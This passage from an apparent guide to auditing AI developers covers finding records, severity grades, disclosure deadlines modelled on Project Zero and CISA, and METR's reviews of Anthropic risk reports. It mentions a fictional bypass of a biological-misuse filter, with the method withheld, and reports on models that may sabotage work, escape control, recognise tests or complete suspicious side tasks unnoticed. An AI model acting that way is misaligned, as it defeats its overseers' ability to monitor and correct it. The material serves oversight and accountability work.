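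The ten-week calendar also leaves no time for a fix that fails its retest. If the auditor shows in week 8 that the tool misses half of the suspicious accounts, the engineers can't repair it and have it retested without delaying the report. The developer should plan for twelve weeks if it can, and announce a launch date only after the retest is over.

An easier improvement is for the auditor to report serious problems as soon as it confirms them instead of waiting for week 5. If the engineers learned about the queue at the end of week 1, they would have six weeks to build the tool instead of two, and the two-week overrun would do no harm. Staff will also find it easier to discuss a problem with an auditor while there is still time to solve it.

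The auditor can also limit the effect of a late fix by retesting each fix when it is ready. It could confirm in week 8 that the filter is back on and that the product manager can no longer loosen it alone. The report would then list only the queue's fix as not independently checked. This works because the suspension tool is separate from the other two safeguards. If the late fix had been a retrained model, the auditor would have to repeat many of the tests from weeks 1 to 4.

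## Recording findings and grading their severity

The developer's engineers have two weeks of the ten-week calendar to fix what the auditor reports. They will lose much of that time if the findings are vague or if the auditor and developer are still arguing about how serious each one is. The two should agree on how to write up a finding and what each severity grade means before testing starts, when neither knows which problems will turn up.

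### What a usable finding contains

If an auditor records only that "the model can be misused", nobody can ever close the finding, because it is true of nearly every capable model and no repair could make it false. The developer can't dispute the finding or learn from it who could misuse the model, for what purpose, or which safeguard should have stopped them.

A finding that someone can close needs nine fields. The table fills them in for the coding model's review queue.

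| Field | What the auditor records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion or claim | What the developer promised or had to do | An employee looks at every suspicious account within a day |
| Evidence | What the auditor observed, and where the proof is | Queue records for June, in which the oldest account had waited nine days |
| Version tested | The model, safeguards and procedures in use at the time | The review procedure as of 30 June |
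| Conditions | How the auditor did the work | Full access to the queue, without advance notice |
| Likely cause | The auditor's best explanation | Too few reviewers (unconfirmed) |
| Possible harm | Who could suffer, and how | An attacker could use the model for over a week before anyone looked |
| Confidence | How sure the auditor is of the facts and of the harm | High about the delay, moderate about the harm |
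| Owner | The person responsible for the fix | The head of account review, by name |
| Proposed remedy | A change, and the result that would show it worked | More reviewers or automatic suspension, so that no suspicious account stays active and unreviewed for more than a day |

Confidence needs its own field because auditors can confuse it with severity. If an auditor is only half sure that a flaw could help someone make a weapon, the finding is severe and uncertain, and calling it minor would hide both facts. The cause should stay marked as unconfirmed until somebody checks it, since engineers who trust a wrong explanation will fix the wrong thing. Recording the version matters most for tests of a model because, as Gomez and colleagues note, people keep finding new ways around its safeguards.

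A finding can be specific without helping an attacker. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in its safeguards that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Roughly 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors could use models without the usual blocking, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. An engineer who reads this knows what to repair, how many people had access, and why the usual logs won't help.

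### Four classes

The auditor then puts each item in one of four classes.

| Class | When it applies | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Someone could plausibly use the gap to cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and no other safeguard that the auditor has tested would reliably stop them | One critical finding rules out a favourable overall conclusion, however good the other results are |
| Major | An important safeguard or procedure doesn't do its job, and serious harm could follow | The auditor includes it in the main conclusion as well as in the list of findings |
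| Minor | The gap is real but adds little risk and wouldn't change a careful reader's conclusion | The auditor checks whether several minor findings together defeat a safeguard, and if so grades them as one major finding |
| Scope limitation | The auditor couldn't get the evidence it needed | The auditor gives no severity grade, but lists the claims it can't support and the worst class of finding that the missing evidence could conceal |

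ISO auditors grade nonconformities as major or minor. AI audits also need a critical grade, because without one, a slow review queue could get the same grade as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

### From possible harm to a grade

A finding's grade should depend on how severe the harm could be, how easily someone could exploit the gap, how many people it exposes, and which other safeguards could prevent the harm. Scoring each factor from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores is a poor way to set the grade, because it can rate a catastrophic flaw the same as a trivial one. For example, if only severity and ease of exploitation are counted, a flaw that could kill thousands but takes great skill to exploit scores 5 × 1 = 5. A flaw that lets any user make the model swear also scores 5 (1 × 5).

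Grading works better when it starts from the worst plausible harm. A finding is critical if that harm is mass casualties, major if it is serious harm to individuals or businesses, and minor if it is anything less. The other three factors together can move the finding by at most one class. It moves down if exploiting it takes rare skill, if very few people could reach the gap, or if another safeguard would stop the attempt. It moves up if exploitation is easy and exposes a great many people. Another auditor could reasonably set these thresholds elsewhere, but a developer that has agreed to them in advance will find it harder to object later.

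Another safeguard should count only if the auditor has tested it and it wouldn't fail at the same time as the first. In the contractor case, one setting disabled both the filter and the logs, so an auditor who assumed that the logs would catch whatever the filter missed would have been wrong.

A finding's severity grade must not be lowered because the flaw is easy to fix. Suppose a filter is off because of one wrong setting that an engineer could correct in a minute. Until someone corrects it, customers can do as much damage as they could if the repair took a year. Lowering the grade for easy repairs would also hide the least excusable cases, in which a developer releases a model with a dangerous flaw it could easily have fixed. Nor should a grade be lowered because the repair is expensive, though auditors are more likely to hear that argument. The effort and expense of a repair affect how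 long the developer needs, so they belong under the proposed remedy.

### A fictional audit

Suppose a developer plans to sell a general-purpose assistant to two million customers. An auditor examines the third launch candidate and reports three findings and a scope limitation.

Finding A is that customers can bypass a safeguard against biological misuse. The auditor grades it critical because the possible harm is mass casualties and every customer would have access.

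Finding B is that employees review reports of misuse later than company policy allows. The limit is 24 hours, but in a random sample of 200 reports, 130 waited longer and one waited 16 days. People who use the assistant for fraud or harassment can therefore carry on for days after a victim complains. The auditor grades this finding as major.

The developer could close finding B on paper by changing its policy to allow 16 days, but this would not make it answer reports of misuse any faster. In a milder case, Anthropic (2026) reports in its record of safety policy changes that it once completed a set of evaluations three days after a three-month interval ended, and then extended the interval to six months. It had a respectable reason, which was to avoid rushed and less reliable tests, and it disclosed the lapse itself. An auditor who finds such a change should still record that the developer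 changed the criterion, and then judge whether the new one is adequate.

Finding C is that a public document misstates a test condition. The developer wrote that it ran each safety test ten times, but it ran each one five times. The auditor recalculates the results and finds that the conclusions still hold, so it grades the finding minor. Such errors are fairly common in long technical documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) corrected a description of a grading change that it had not yet applied to the runs behind its published scores. A misstatement that made an unsafe model look safe would deserve a higher grade.

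Item D is a scope limitation. The developer claims that it removed certain biology papers from the training data. The auditor asked for the training records to check this, and the developer withheld them as trade secrets. The claim may well be true, but the auditor can't confirm it.

The complete record of finding A might look as follows. It leaves out the method, which the auditor keeps in a restricted annex.

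| Field | Finding A |
|---|---|
| Criterion or claim | The developer's safety policy: ordinary customers can't get meaningful help with biological weapons from the assistant |
| Evidence | Two testers made 40 attempts and got past the filter in 9. Two biologists, working separately, judged that 6 of the 9 answers gave meaningful help. The restricted annex holds the transcripts |
| Version tested | Launch candidate 3, with the filter and instructions planned for release |
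| Conditions | Ordinary paid accounts with no special access. The testers were specialists and needed 11 hours for their first success |
| Likely cause | Gaps in the examples that the developer used to train the filter (unconfirmed) |
| Possible harm | Help for someone who wants to make a biological weapon and lacks the knowledge, with possible mass casualties. All two million customers would have access |
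| Existing safeguards | Account monitoring raised no alarm about any of the 9 successes within 48 hours. Human review is slow (finding B) |
| Grade | Critical |
| Confidence | High that the bypass works, moderate about how much it would help a real attacker |
| Owner | The head of safeguards, by name |
| Proposed remedy | Retrain the filter on a wider range of examples. The fix works if independent testers can no longer get meaningful help from the version meant for release |
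| Developer's response | Accepts the facts and disputes the grade |

The record adds three fields to the basic nine: the grade, the existing safeguards that helped to determine it, and the developer's response. It also shows why the auditor should read the findings together. Finding B weakens an argument the developer might have made, that reviewers would catch anyone who got past the filter. Only people who need the annex to make or check the repair should see it, and the auditor should log who opens it.

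### What financial auditors do when evidence is missing

Item D resembles a familiar problem in accounting, where a company sometimes can't or won't produce its records. The international standard for such cases is ISA 705, *Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, from the IAASB, the board that sets international auditing standards. An auditor who can't give a clean opinion chooses between three others. According to the version from XRB, New Zealand's standard-setter, the choice depends on whether the accounts are materially wrong or the auditor merely lacks the evidence to tell, and on whether the effects are "pervasive". An error is material if it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts.

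If the problem is material but confined, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which means the accounts are fair except for the matter described. If the accounts are wrong and the effects are pervasive, the auditor gives an adverse opinion, which means the accounts aren't fair. If the auditor lacks evidence and the possible effects are pervasive, it issues a disclaimer and gives no opinion.

The IAASB's definition of pervasive effects includes the possible effects of any errors that went undetected because the auditor couldn't get enough evidence. The auditor therefore judges missing evidence by the errors that might have gone undetected. The four-class scale's rule for scope limitations is based on this idea.

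In the fictional audit, item D concerns one claim, so the auditor could qualify its conclusion by excluding the claim about training data. If the developer had also withheld the filter's test results and the records of misuse reports, the auditor would have little left to judge and should disclaim a conclusion. For finding A, the auditor has evidence that contradicts the developer's claim, so its conclusion on biological misuse should be adverse.

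Financial auditors also have a procedure for when a client restricts their work after they have accepted the job. They ask management to lift the restriction and go to the board if management refuses. If they can't get the evidence another way and the possible effects on the financial statements are pervasive, they resign where that is practical and lawful. If they can't resign, they state in their report that they are unable to give an opinion. An AI auditor could copy these steps almost unchanged.

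A disclaimer has less force in AI, however. Lenders and investors expect audited accounts, so a company whose auditor disclaims will have trouble with both. A developer that volunteered for an audit may be able to file the disclaimer away and say nothing about it. It might even prefer a disclaimer. If training records would reveal a critical finding, and the only consequence of withholding them is a line in a list of limitations, a calculating developer will withhold them. The auditor can reduce this temptation by writing beside item D that the missing records could conceal a critical finding.

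### Corrections, disagreement and bargaining

When the auditor sends its draft for factual checking, the developer's reply usually mixes corrections with objections, and the auditor has to separate them.

Suppose the developer makes three points about finding A. First, it says the testers needed 14 hours for their first success, not 11. The auditor confirms this in the logs and corrects the record. Second, it says the filter still blocks 99% of the requests in the company's own test set. This is true, and the auditor adds it, but the finding stands because the criterion was the policy's promise about ordinary customers. Third, it says the grade should be major because only specialists could find the bypass. The auditor disagrees because a specialist who finds the bypass can describe it to anyone.

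The last point is a real disagreement, and the record should preserve it. The auditor's grade stands, the developer's objection appears next to it in the developer's own words, and the auditor replies briefly. Readers can then see whether the two disagree about the facts, the grade or the remedy. Requiring them to agree on the wording would produce a vaguer text that neither believes.

Grades can also fall without any new evidence. A manager may question whether to call a finding "critical" so close to launch. The developer may promise to start the repair the next day and suggest that the grade reflect this, or someone may propose splitting the finding into several smaller ones that each look minor. The auditor's managers may also want the developer to hire them again. None of this requires anyone to lie, and each concession can seem reasonable by itself. As in the certification schemes,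 the pressure to lower grades grows with the consequences attached to the highest ones.

The best protection against unjustified changes to a grade is probably a history of each grade. The auditor records the first grade and its date, and can change it only by recording the new fact that justifies the change. Neither a promise to fix the problem nor the launch date counts. Someone at the auditing organisation who has no contact with the client should approve any reduction. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders who rely on public information often can't tell whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. Publishing the history would let them see at least the changes that the auditor recorded.

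### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR and Anthropic have produced the most detailed public example of graded disagreement in AI. Anthropic writes risk reports on how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed some of them with access to unpublished material. In a first trial, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of a model contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low and recommended measures including incident tracking and additional tests.

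Two later METR reviews concern Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines the risk that the model would sabotage work or escape control. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the risk that the model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed both times that the risk was very low, but thought parts of Anthropic's argument were weak.

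METR grades an issue as minor if it is very unlikely to change the key conclusion, significant if it creates meaningful uncertainty without affecting that conclusion, and critical if it is likely to affect the conclusion. Unlike the four-class scale, which measures danger to people, these grades measure how much an issue weakens an argument. METR's scale suits a review of a written case for safety, but it would suit finding A less well, because a bypass is just as dangerous if the developer never claimed to prevent it.

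The table follows four issues that METR originally graded significant.

| What METR disputed | What Anthropic did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gave too little information on whether training rewarded the model for seeking power | Shared scan results privately and had people check the 4% of training environments where the scan had failed | METR lowered the grade to minor |
| The main argument considered reinforcement learning as the source of misaligned goals and neglected other stages of training | Revised its report | METR removed the issue |
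| The model may recognise that it is in a test, which makes good behaviour there less informative | Made no revision that satisfied METR | The issue remained significant |
| Anthropic wrote that no survey participant believed the model met a danger threshold, although one had never directly answered | Told METR about the missing answer | METR removed the issue from its updated review because it expected a correction |

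Anthropic's changes to the sabotage report led METR to remove two significant issues and six minor ones, plus one that METR and Anthropic had already settled privately. That is a good result for three weeks' work, but the changes mostly improved a written argument, and rewriting a paragraph is much easier than repairing a safeguard. METR also recommended changes in practice, such as monitoring nearly 100% of the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, up from 10%. Its review doesn't record whether Anthropic agreed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* tells external reviewers to recommend ways to reduce risk, but its section on external review doesn't require the company to respond. A field for the developer's response would fill this gap.

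The survey resembles finding C, but much more depended on it. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five gave answers other than "unlikely". After Anthropic contacted them, four changed their answers and the fifth never directly answered the question. The survey was the main evidence that the model was not dangerous in this way, so METR was right to treat one miscounted answer as more than a minor error. METR also noted that the lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so the risk could have been large even if all 16 employees had chosen it. It suggested adding an option such as "less than 1%".

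METR removed the miscounted answer from its updated review before Anthropic published a correction. An auditor who did this in a finding record would be closing the finding when the developer had only promised a fix. METR avoided misleading anyone by publishing both versions, explaining the differences, and recommending the original (METR, 2026). It also labels issues it dropped because of private information, so readers know a reason exists even though they can't check it.

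Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was good at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then privately told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. An auditor who corrects one test result should check whether the same error affected others.

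Anthropic could veto publication of both reviews. It didn't use the veto, and the only redaction was METR's rewording of one minor issue to reveal less about training. Still, a reviewer who knows that a client can block the whole document has a reason to choose milder grades, and outsiders can't rule out that this happened. METR wants to limit clients' control to redactions. It has already published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) under agreements that gave the participating companies no right to approve it.

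METR graded no issue critical in either review. In the review of automated research, however, it would have asked for much more information if it had lacked evidence from outside Anthropic's report, and would have graded some issues critical if the answers weren't good enough. Part of that outside evidence was that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating dangerous research. An auditor working before release can't draw on public use of the model, so given the same thin survey, it would have to get stronger evidence from the developer or give a worse grade.

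## Deciding which findings carry a deadline

A severity grade describes how dangerous a gap is but doesn't oblige the developer to close it. The contract has to create that obligation, which can be strict enough to stop a launch or so loose that the developer can ignore it.

### Four rules for an open finding

A release gate bars the developer from releasing the model until a stated condition is met, such as a fix passing an independent test. A deadline after release allows the launch but sets a date by which the developer must fix the finding and a consequence for missing it. Under a duty to fix or explain, the developer must either fix the finding or say publicly why it hasn't. A recommendation has no date or consequence. Brundage and colleagues list recommendations among the standard parts of an audit report, so most audits will probably contain some.

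| Rule | Can the developer release with the finding open? | What the developer loses by doing nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release gate | No | The launch | If nobody knows how to fix the problem, the model may never come out |
| Dated deadline after release | Yes | Whatever the contract says, once the date passes | The public carries the risk until then |
| Fix or explain publicly | Yes | Some reputation | A well-written excuse satisfies the rule |
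| Recommendation | Yes | Nothing | The developer can simply forget it |

One audit can use all four. The choice for each finding depends mainly on how bad the harm could be and whether anyone knows how to fix the problem.

### What a date adds

The signatories of the White House Accord promised to resolve issues "promptly". If an auditor finds a slow review queue in October, the developer can say in March that it is still fixing the queue as promptly as it can, and nobody can show that it has broken its promise. If it had promised a fix by 1 December, everyone who knew about the promise would know on 2 December that the fix was late.

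A deadline also makes it harder to assume that the repair is somebody else's job. In *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, a study of how quickly organisations repair software flaws, Edwards (2024) reports that experts blame delays partly on unclear responsibility. Security teams often find the flaws but depend on IT teams to install the repairs. Because someone will have to explain a missed deadline, managers have a reason to decide early which team is responsible.

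The most direct benefit of a deadline is that it limits how long a finding stays open, and so how long the harm could happen. But this only works if developers meet the deadline, or if the consequence of missing it removes the risk. Software security has the best records of whether companies meet such deadlines.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for security flaws in software made by Google and other companies. Its *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days from the team's report to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. Otherwise it publishes on day 90. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days to release a patch.

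A vendor that has nearly finished a fix can ask for another 14 days if it names a specific release day before the deadline expires. Google (2015) introduced this grace period after finding itself about to publish flaws two days before a vendor's regular monthly update.

Google Project Zero (2019), in a set of answers last updated in July 2025, counts 1,927 vulnerabilities since the grace period began.

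| Outcome | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor fixed it within 90 days | 1,629 | 85% |
| Vendor fixed it in the grace period | 238 | 12% |
| Project Zero published it unfixed | 60 | 3% |

For more than a decade before they had deadlines, the team's researchers let vendors decide when to publish. Many fixes took over six months, and vendors never fixed some flaws. Under the deadlines, one vendor's response time improved by 40% and another released security updates twice as often.

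This record is impressive, but there is no control group, and Google is judging its own policy. Vendors were probably getting better at security anyway, and some would have fixed their flaws within 90 days without a deadline. The 14-day grace period provides better evidence, because vendors used it to fix 80% of the 298 flaws still open on day 90. At the average pace of the first 90 days, they would have fixed only about a quarter. Repairs naturally cluster towards the end of a project, so this doesn't prove that the deadline caused the rush, but it suggests that many vendors were working to meet the deadline.

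Since July 2025, the team has also announced each report within about a week, naming the vendor, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that the announcement is meant to help companies that build the vendor's software into their own products, because they often take a long time to pass a fix on to users. The announcement also lets outsiders see when a flaw is being neglected, without telling attackers how to exploit it.

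Publicity is apparently not always enough to get flaws fixed on time, even when the same company sets the deadline and makes the product. As of 3 November, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* register for 2026 lists 44 reports still within their deadlines, 57 closed reports and six that are past the deadline and unfixed. Five of those six concern Android or Pixel phones, which are Google's own products. Google had known about two of the Pixel flaws for 231 days.

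### Does publication speed up repairs?

Project Zero's only penalty is publication, so its policy depends on vendors wanting to avoid it. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010) studied how vendors responded when somebody published a vulnerability, using records from CERT, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and the security site SecurityFocus. They estimated that publication made a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, a 2% chance of releasing a patch on a given day would rise to nearly 5%.

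The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the study's data from 2001 to 2003, and the curve seems to contradict the idea that publication speeds up fixes. But the plot doesn't adjust for any other differences between published and private flaws. If researchers tend to keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fix those first, published flaws will look slow to fix even if publication helps. The statistical estimate therefore deserves more weight, though both describe an industry that has changed a great deal since 2003.

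Other research found a drawback to publishing early. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 vulnerabilities with publicly known exploits. When someone published working attack code before a patch existed, companies showed no more urgency about fixing the flaw, and criminals got a head start. Every flaw in the sample had been exploited, so the analysis can't show how often early publication does no harm.

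These results are compatible if most of the benefit comes from the threat of publication. A vendor that expects its flaw to be published on day 90 has a reason to fix it before then. Once the details are public, the threat is gone and attackers may benefit. The penalty for missing a deadline should therefore be unpleasant for the developer without making the public less safe.

### CISA's deadlines for US agencies

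The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities since November 2021. Each entry has a deadline, usually between one week and six months, that binds federal civilian agencies but is only advice for everyone else. The difference allows a rough comparison between organisations that had to meet a date and those that merely knew about it.

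Edwards made that comparison for Bitsight, a security company that scans the internet for vulnerable systems. He used 2023 data on more than a million organisations and about a fifth of the catalogue. Overall, organisations fixed only 40% of the vulnerabilities by CISA's deadline. Federal agencies fixed 63% more of them on time than other organisations, a difference of about 15 percentage points. Agencies fixed 53.6% of critical flaws with a one-week deadline on time, while other organisations fixed 34.2%.

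Agencies managed this even though, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, CISA didn't penalise those that missed a deadline. They did have to report their progress, and CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that set the rules, required reports as often as every two weeks from agencies that hadn't joined a shared dashboard. A binding date and regular reporting may therefore have some effect even without penalties. But federal agencies differ from other organisations in many ways, including their budgets and the other security rules they follow, so the directive may not explain the whole gap.

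Organisations also seemed to respond more to a flaw's severity than to its deadline. They fixed half of the catalogue's vulnerabilities within 175 days, compared with 621 days for other vulnerabilities. But the catalogue contains many more critical flaws, and organisations fixed medium-severity flaws at almost the same speed whether or not the catalogue listed them. An official deadline that nobody enforces probably does little to speed up fixes at most organisations.

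CISA (2026) has since replaced these rules with a directive, announced on 10 June, that bases deadlines on whether a system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. According to VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*, agencies will have 3, 14 or 60 days to fix a flaw, and can leave the least risky ones until the next scheduled upgrade. In some cases they must also check whether an attacker got in before the repair, which would be sensible for AI developers too. Garrity, writing for the security firm VulnCheck, reports that agencies have 180 days from the announcement to meet the new deadlines. That period ends on 7 December 2026, so it's too early to know whether the new approach works better.

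### Objections to deadlines

Any particular number of days is somewhat arbitrary. Google used to recommend 60 days for critical flaws and now allows 90, and Edwards couldn't tell why CISA chose its periods. But an imperfect date can still be useful if the developer knows it in advance and can realistically meet it. Experience can also improve the rules. In 2020, Project Zero published every flaw on day 90, even if the vendor had fixed it on day 20. Its present system gives users 30 days to install a patch (Willis, 2021).

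Microsoft objected to any specific deadline, arguing that patching is a delicate balance between quality and timeliness, according to Dark Reading's *Google Sets New 'Aggressive' 7-Day Deadline For Vendors*. The concern is reasonable, since a bad repair can break other things, but it supports a short extension for a developer that has nearly finished, as Project Zero allows, better than it supports having no deadline.

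Engineers in a hurry may also fix only what the auditor demonstrated. For finding A in the fictional audit, the bypass of the safeguard against biological misuse, the developer could train its filter to block the nine successful requests and leave hundreds of similar ones unblocked. Security Magazine reports that since 2020 Project Zero has added incomplete fixes to the existing report without granting a new deadline. An audit contract can copy this rule and define a fix by its result, so that blocking the nine requests doesn't count if testers can still get help with a similar one.

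Deadlines give developers another reason to argue for lower grades. Project Zero mostly avoids this because nearly every flaw gets the same 90 days, so a vendor gains no time by calling a flaw less serious. The team says it rarely disagrees with vendors about severity. An AI auditor could give all major findings the same maximum time to be fixed. The distinction between critical and major would still matter a lot if only critical findings stop a launch, so the auditor should expect most arguments to be about that distinction.

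A deadline can also draw attention away from worse problems. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline. If an AI developer did the same, its engineers might fix a harmless flaw that had a deadline before a dangerous one that the company's own staff had found. This is a good reason to set deadlines for only a few findings, as CISA now does by letting agencies defer the least risky flaws.

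The most serious objection to deadlines in a voluntary audit is that developers may refuse to take part. Project Zero doesn't need a vendor's permission to examine its product and publish what it finds, so its success is little evidence of how many companies would agree to such terms. An auditor can make the terms easier to accept by letting the developer propose its own dates and by reserving the strictest rules for the most dangerous findings. If a developer still refuses, the auditor can offer a confidential learning audit. These measures don't fully answer the objection, because deadlines could still drive away the developers with the most to fix. The remaining audits could then look excellent but do little for public safety.

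### Models that nobody can patch

Project Zero's 97% is a poor guide to how often AI developers could fix a model's behaviour on time, because the software evidence concerns flaws that somebody usually knows how to repair. CISA lists a vulnerability only if a remedy is available. A programmer who finds the faulty lines can change them and check that the attack no longer works. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, so it has no faulty lines to change. To stop it giving dangerous answers, the developer usually has to train it further or add a filter. Further training may teach the model to refuse the requests in the test while leaving the dangerous knowledge in place.

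Publication is also a more dangerous penalty in AI than in conventional software. Project Zero argues that its disclosures rarely help attackers, because it typically publishes only one part of an attack and the rest takes a lot of skilled work. But a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards may work for anyone who can copy and paste it. If a developer misses a deadline for fixing such a bypass, publishing the method would endanger the public as well as penalise the developer. Restricting the model or withdrawing the auditor's favourable statement would be better.

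An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, whereas a software vendor's repair for a phone may take months to reach users. The developer loses this advantage if it lets people download the model, because it can't recall their copies. A deadline after release is then nearly useless for flaws in the model itself, so a developer that plans to publish its model needs to fix serious flaws first.

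If nobody knows how to remove the cause of a problem, the contract can still set a date for reducing the risk. The developer could switch off the affected function, block a whole topic or limit access to customers it has vetted. Project Zero occasionally allows more time for very hard repairs. It allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws. But it has extended only 10 deadlines in 2,103 cases, so vendors can't count on getting an extension.

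The evidence applies best to findings about the company. Hiring reviewers or taking away a manager's power to loosen a filter is ordinary management work, and a developer can estimate the time needed about as well as any other company could.

### What an open finding costs

Finding B in the fictional audit is that employees review reports of misuse too slowly. Suppose the developer needs six weeks to hire and train more reviewers. If it launches without waiting, each of those weeks carries a 2% chance of serious harm costing 100 units, such as a large fraud that a prompt review would have stopped. Delaying the launch costs 1.5 units a week. The developer could instead launch on time but temporarily stop new customers from using the assistant to send messages in bulk, which would cost 0.5 units a week and cut the risk by 80%. All of these numbers are illustrative.

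| Option | Cost of delay or restriction | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unfixed | 0 | 6 × 2% × 100 = 12 | 12 |
| Delay for six weeks | 6 × 1.5 = 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Release with the restriction | 6 × 0.5 = 3 | 12 × 20% = 2.4 | 5.4 |

The restriction is clearly the best option, and it would still be the best if some of the numbers were wrong. It is better than a delay as long as it cuts the risk by more than half. With the other numbers unchanged, it is the best option when the weekly chance of harm is between about 0.6% and 5%. If the chance is lower, the developer might as well release without a restriction, and if it is higher, the developer should wait.

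The length of the repair doesn't affect the ranking, because each total grows at a steady rate, but it does affect the size of the loss. With the restriction in place, every extra week adds 0.9 units of loss, so a repair that drifts from six weeks to thirty raises the loss from 5.4 units to 27. The developer would have little reason to hurry, because most customers would barely notice the restriction. A deadline is useful here because it stops a temporary measure from becoming permanent.

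The totals also don't show who bears the costs. The developer pays for a delay or a restriction, while victims of fraud bear much of the harm. If the developer bears only a quarter of the harm, releasing unfixed costs it 3, releasing with the restriction costs it 3.6 and delaying costs it 9. A developer that looked only at its own costs would therefore release unfixed, which is the worst option for society. It would choose the restriction voluntarily only if it bore more than about 31% of the harm. A calculation like this can help an auditor choose a rule, but the developer shouldn't be the one doing the calculation.

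### Why catastrophic risks need a fixed gate

The same method gives almost no guidance for finding A, where the possible harm is mass casualties. Suppose that harm counts as a million units. If the weekly chance of it is one in a million, releasing the model with the finding unfixed for six weeks has an expected harm of 6 units, which is less than the 9 units for a delay. If the weekly chance is one in ten thousand, the expected harm is 600 units. Nobody can tell which chance is closer to the truth. The auditor's 40 attempts show that the bypass works fairly often, but they don't show how many customers want to build a weapon or how many of those could manage the remaining steps.

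A small chance of error in the analysis can also matter more than the estimate it produces. Suppose an expert estimates the weekly chance at one in a million but admits a 1% chance of having made a basic mistake, in which case the true figure is one in a thousand. The average is then about 11 in a million, and the expected harm over six weeks rises from 6 to about 66. That is enough to reverse the decision, and few people could honestly claim to be more than 99% certain about biological misuse of a new model.

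Averages are also less suitable when the worst case is irreversible. A developer that slightly underestimates the risk of fraud can compensate the victims and correct its estimate for the next model, but it can't do either after mass casualties. The estimates are also so uncertain that a manager who wants to launch can nearly always find a defensible one that favours launching.

A fixed gate avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the probability. The two sides agree before testing, when neither knows whether the rule will delay the release, that the developer won't release a model with an open critical finding. The gate will sometimes hold back a model that would have done no harm, and the people it would have helped will lose out. That loss may be large if the model would have been useful in medicine. But a developer can often avoid most of it by removing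 the dangerous function and launching the rest, and the harm from releasing a dangerous model is far greater.

A gate makes less sense for ordinary harms. If every major finding stopped a launch, the developer in the calculation would lose 9 to avoid a problem that a restriction could have handled with a loss of 5.4. The developer would also have more reason to hide such problems or refuse the audit.

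### A rule for each finding

Under this reasoning, each item in the fictional audit gets a different arrangement. The exact periods matter less than agreeing on them before testing starts.

| Item | Rule | Who sets the date | Extension | What follows automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bypass of the safeguard against biological misuse (critical) | Release gate | No date | None | The model stays unreleased until independent testers can no longer get meaningful help |
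| B: slow review of misuse reports (major) | Dated deadline with an interim restriction, six weeks after the planned launch | The auditor, after hearing the developer's estimate | One, of up to three weeks | Nobody can use the assistant for bulk messages, and the auditor's favourable statement lapses |
| C: wrong number of test runs in a public document (minor) | Fix or explain publicly, within 14 days | The contract | None | The auditor publishes the correct number |
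| D: training records withheld (scope limitation) | Supply the records or explain publicly, within 30 days | The contract | One, of up to 14 days, to arrange secure access | The auditor marks the claim as unverified, and the developer can't use it to argue that finding A is less serious |

The gate for finding A should cover the selected partners who often get a model early, since an attacker at one of those companies could use the bypass too. The developer's engineers need some access to repair the filter, but other employees don't need an unrestricted copy in the meantime. No executive should be able to open the gate by accepting the risk for the company, because the company would bear very little of it.

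Finding C carries a deadline because the correction takes a few minutes and readers shouldn't have to rely on a number that the developer knows is wrong. It could have been a recommendation, since the document's conclusions still hold, but recommendations are better suited to improvements that go beyond the criteria. For example, the auditor might suggest that the developer run each safety test twenty times in future. That would be good practice, but the developer never promised it.

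Item D needs a different kind of duty, a public explanation, because the auditor hasn't found anything to fix. The developer may have a good reason to protect its training records, and the explanation lets it give that reason. But it shouldn't benefit from keeping them secret. If it wants to argue that the bypass in finding A is harmless because the model never saw the relevant biology papers, it has to let someone check the records.

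### Setting and extending the date for finding B

The developer's engineers should propose the deadline because they know best how long it takes to hire reviewers. They also have an interest in a late date, so the auditor should decide, within a maximum that the contract sets for all major findings, perhaps twelve weeks. The two sides should write the deadline as a calendar date so that a delayed launch doesn't give the developer an excuse to start later. If the launch slips by a month, the developer then has an extra month to finish before the public is exposed.

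The member of the auditor's staff who approves changes to grades, and who has no contact with the client, could also decide on extensions. The developer would have to ask before the deadline and provide four things:

- evidence of the work it has already done, such as signed contracts with new reviewers
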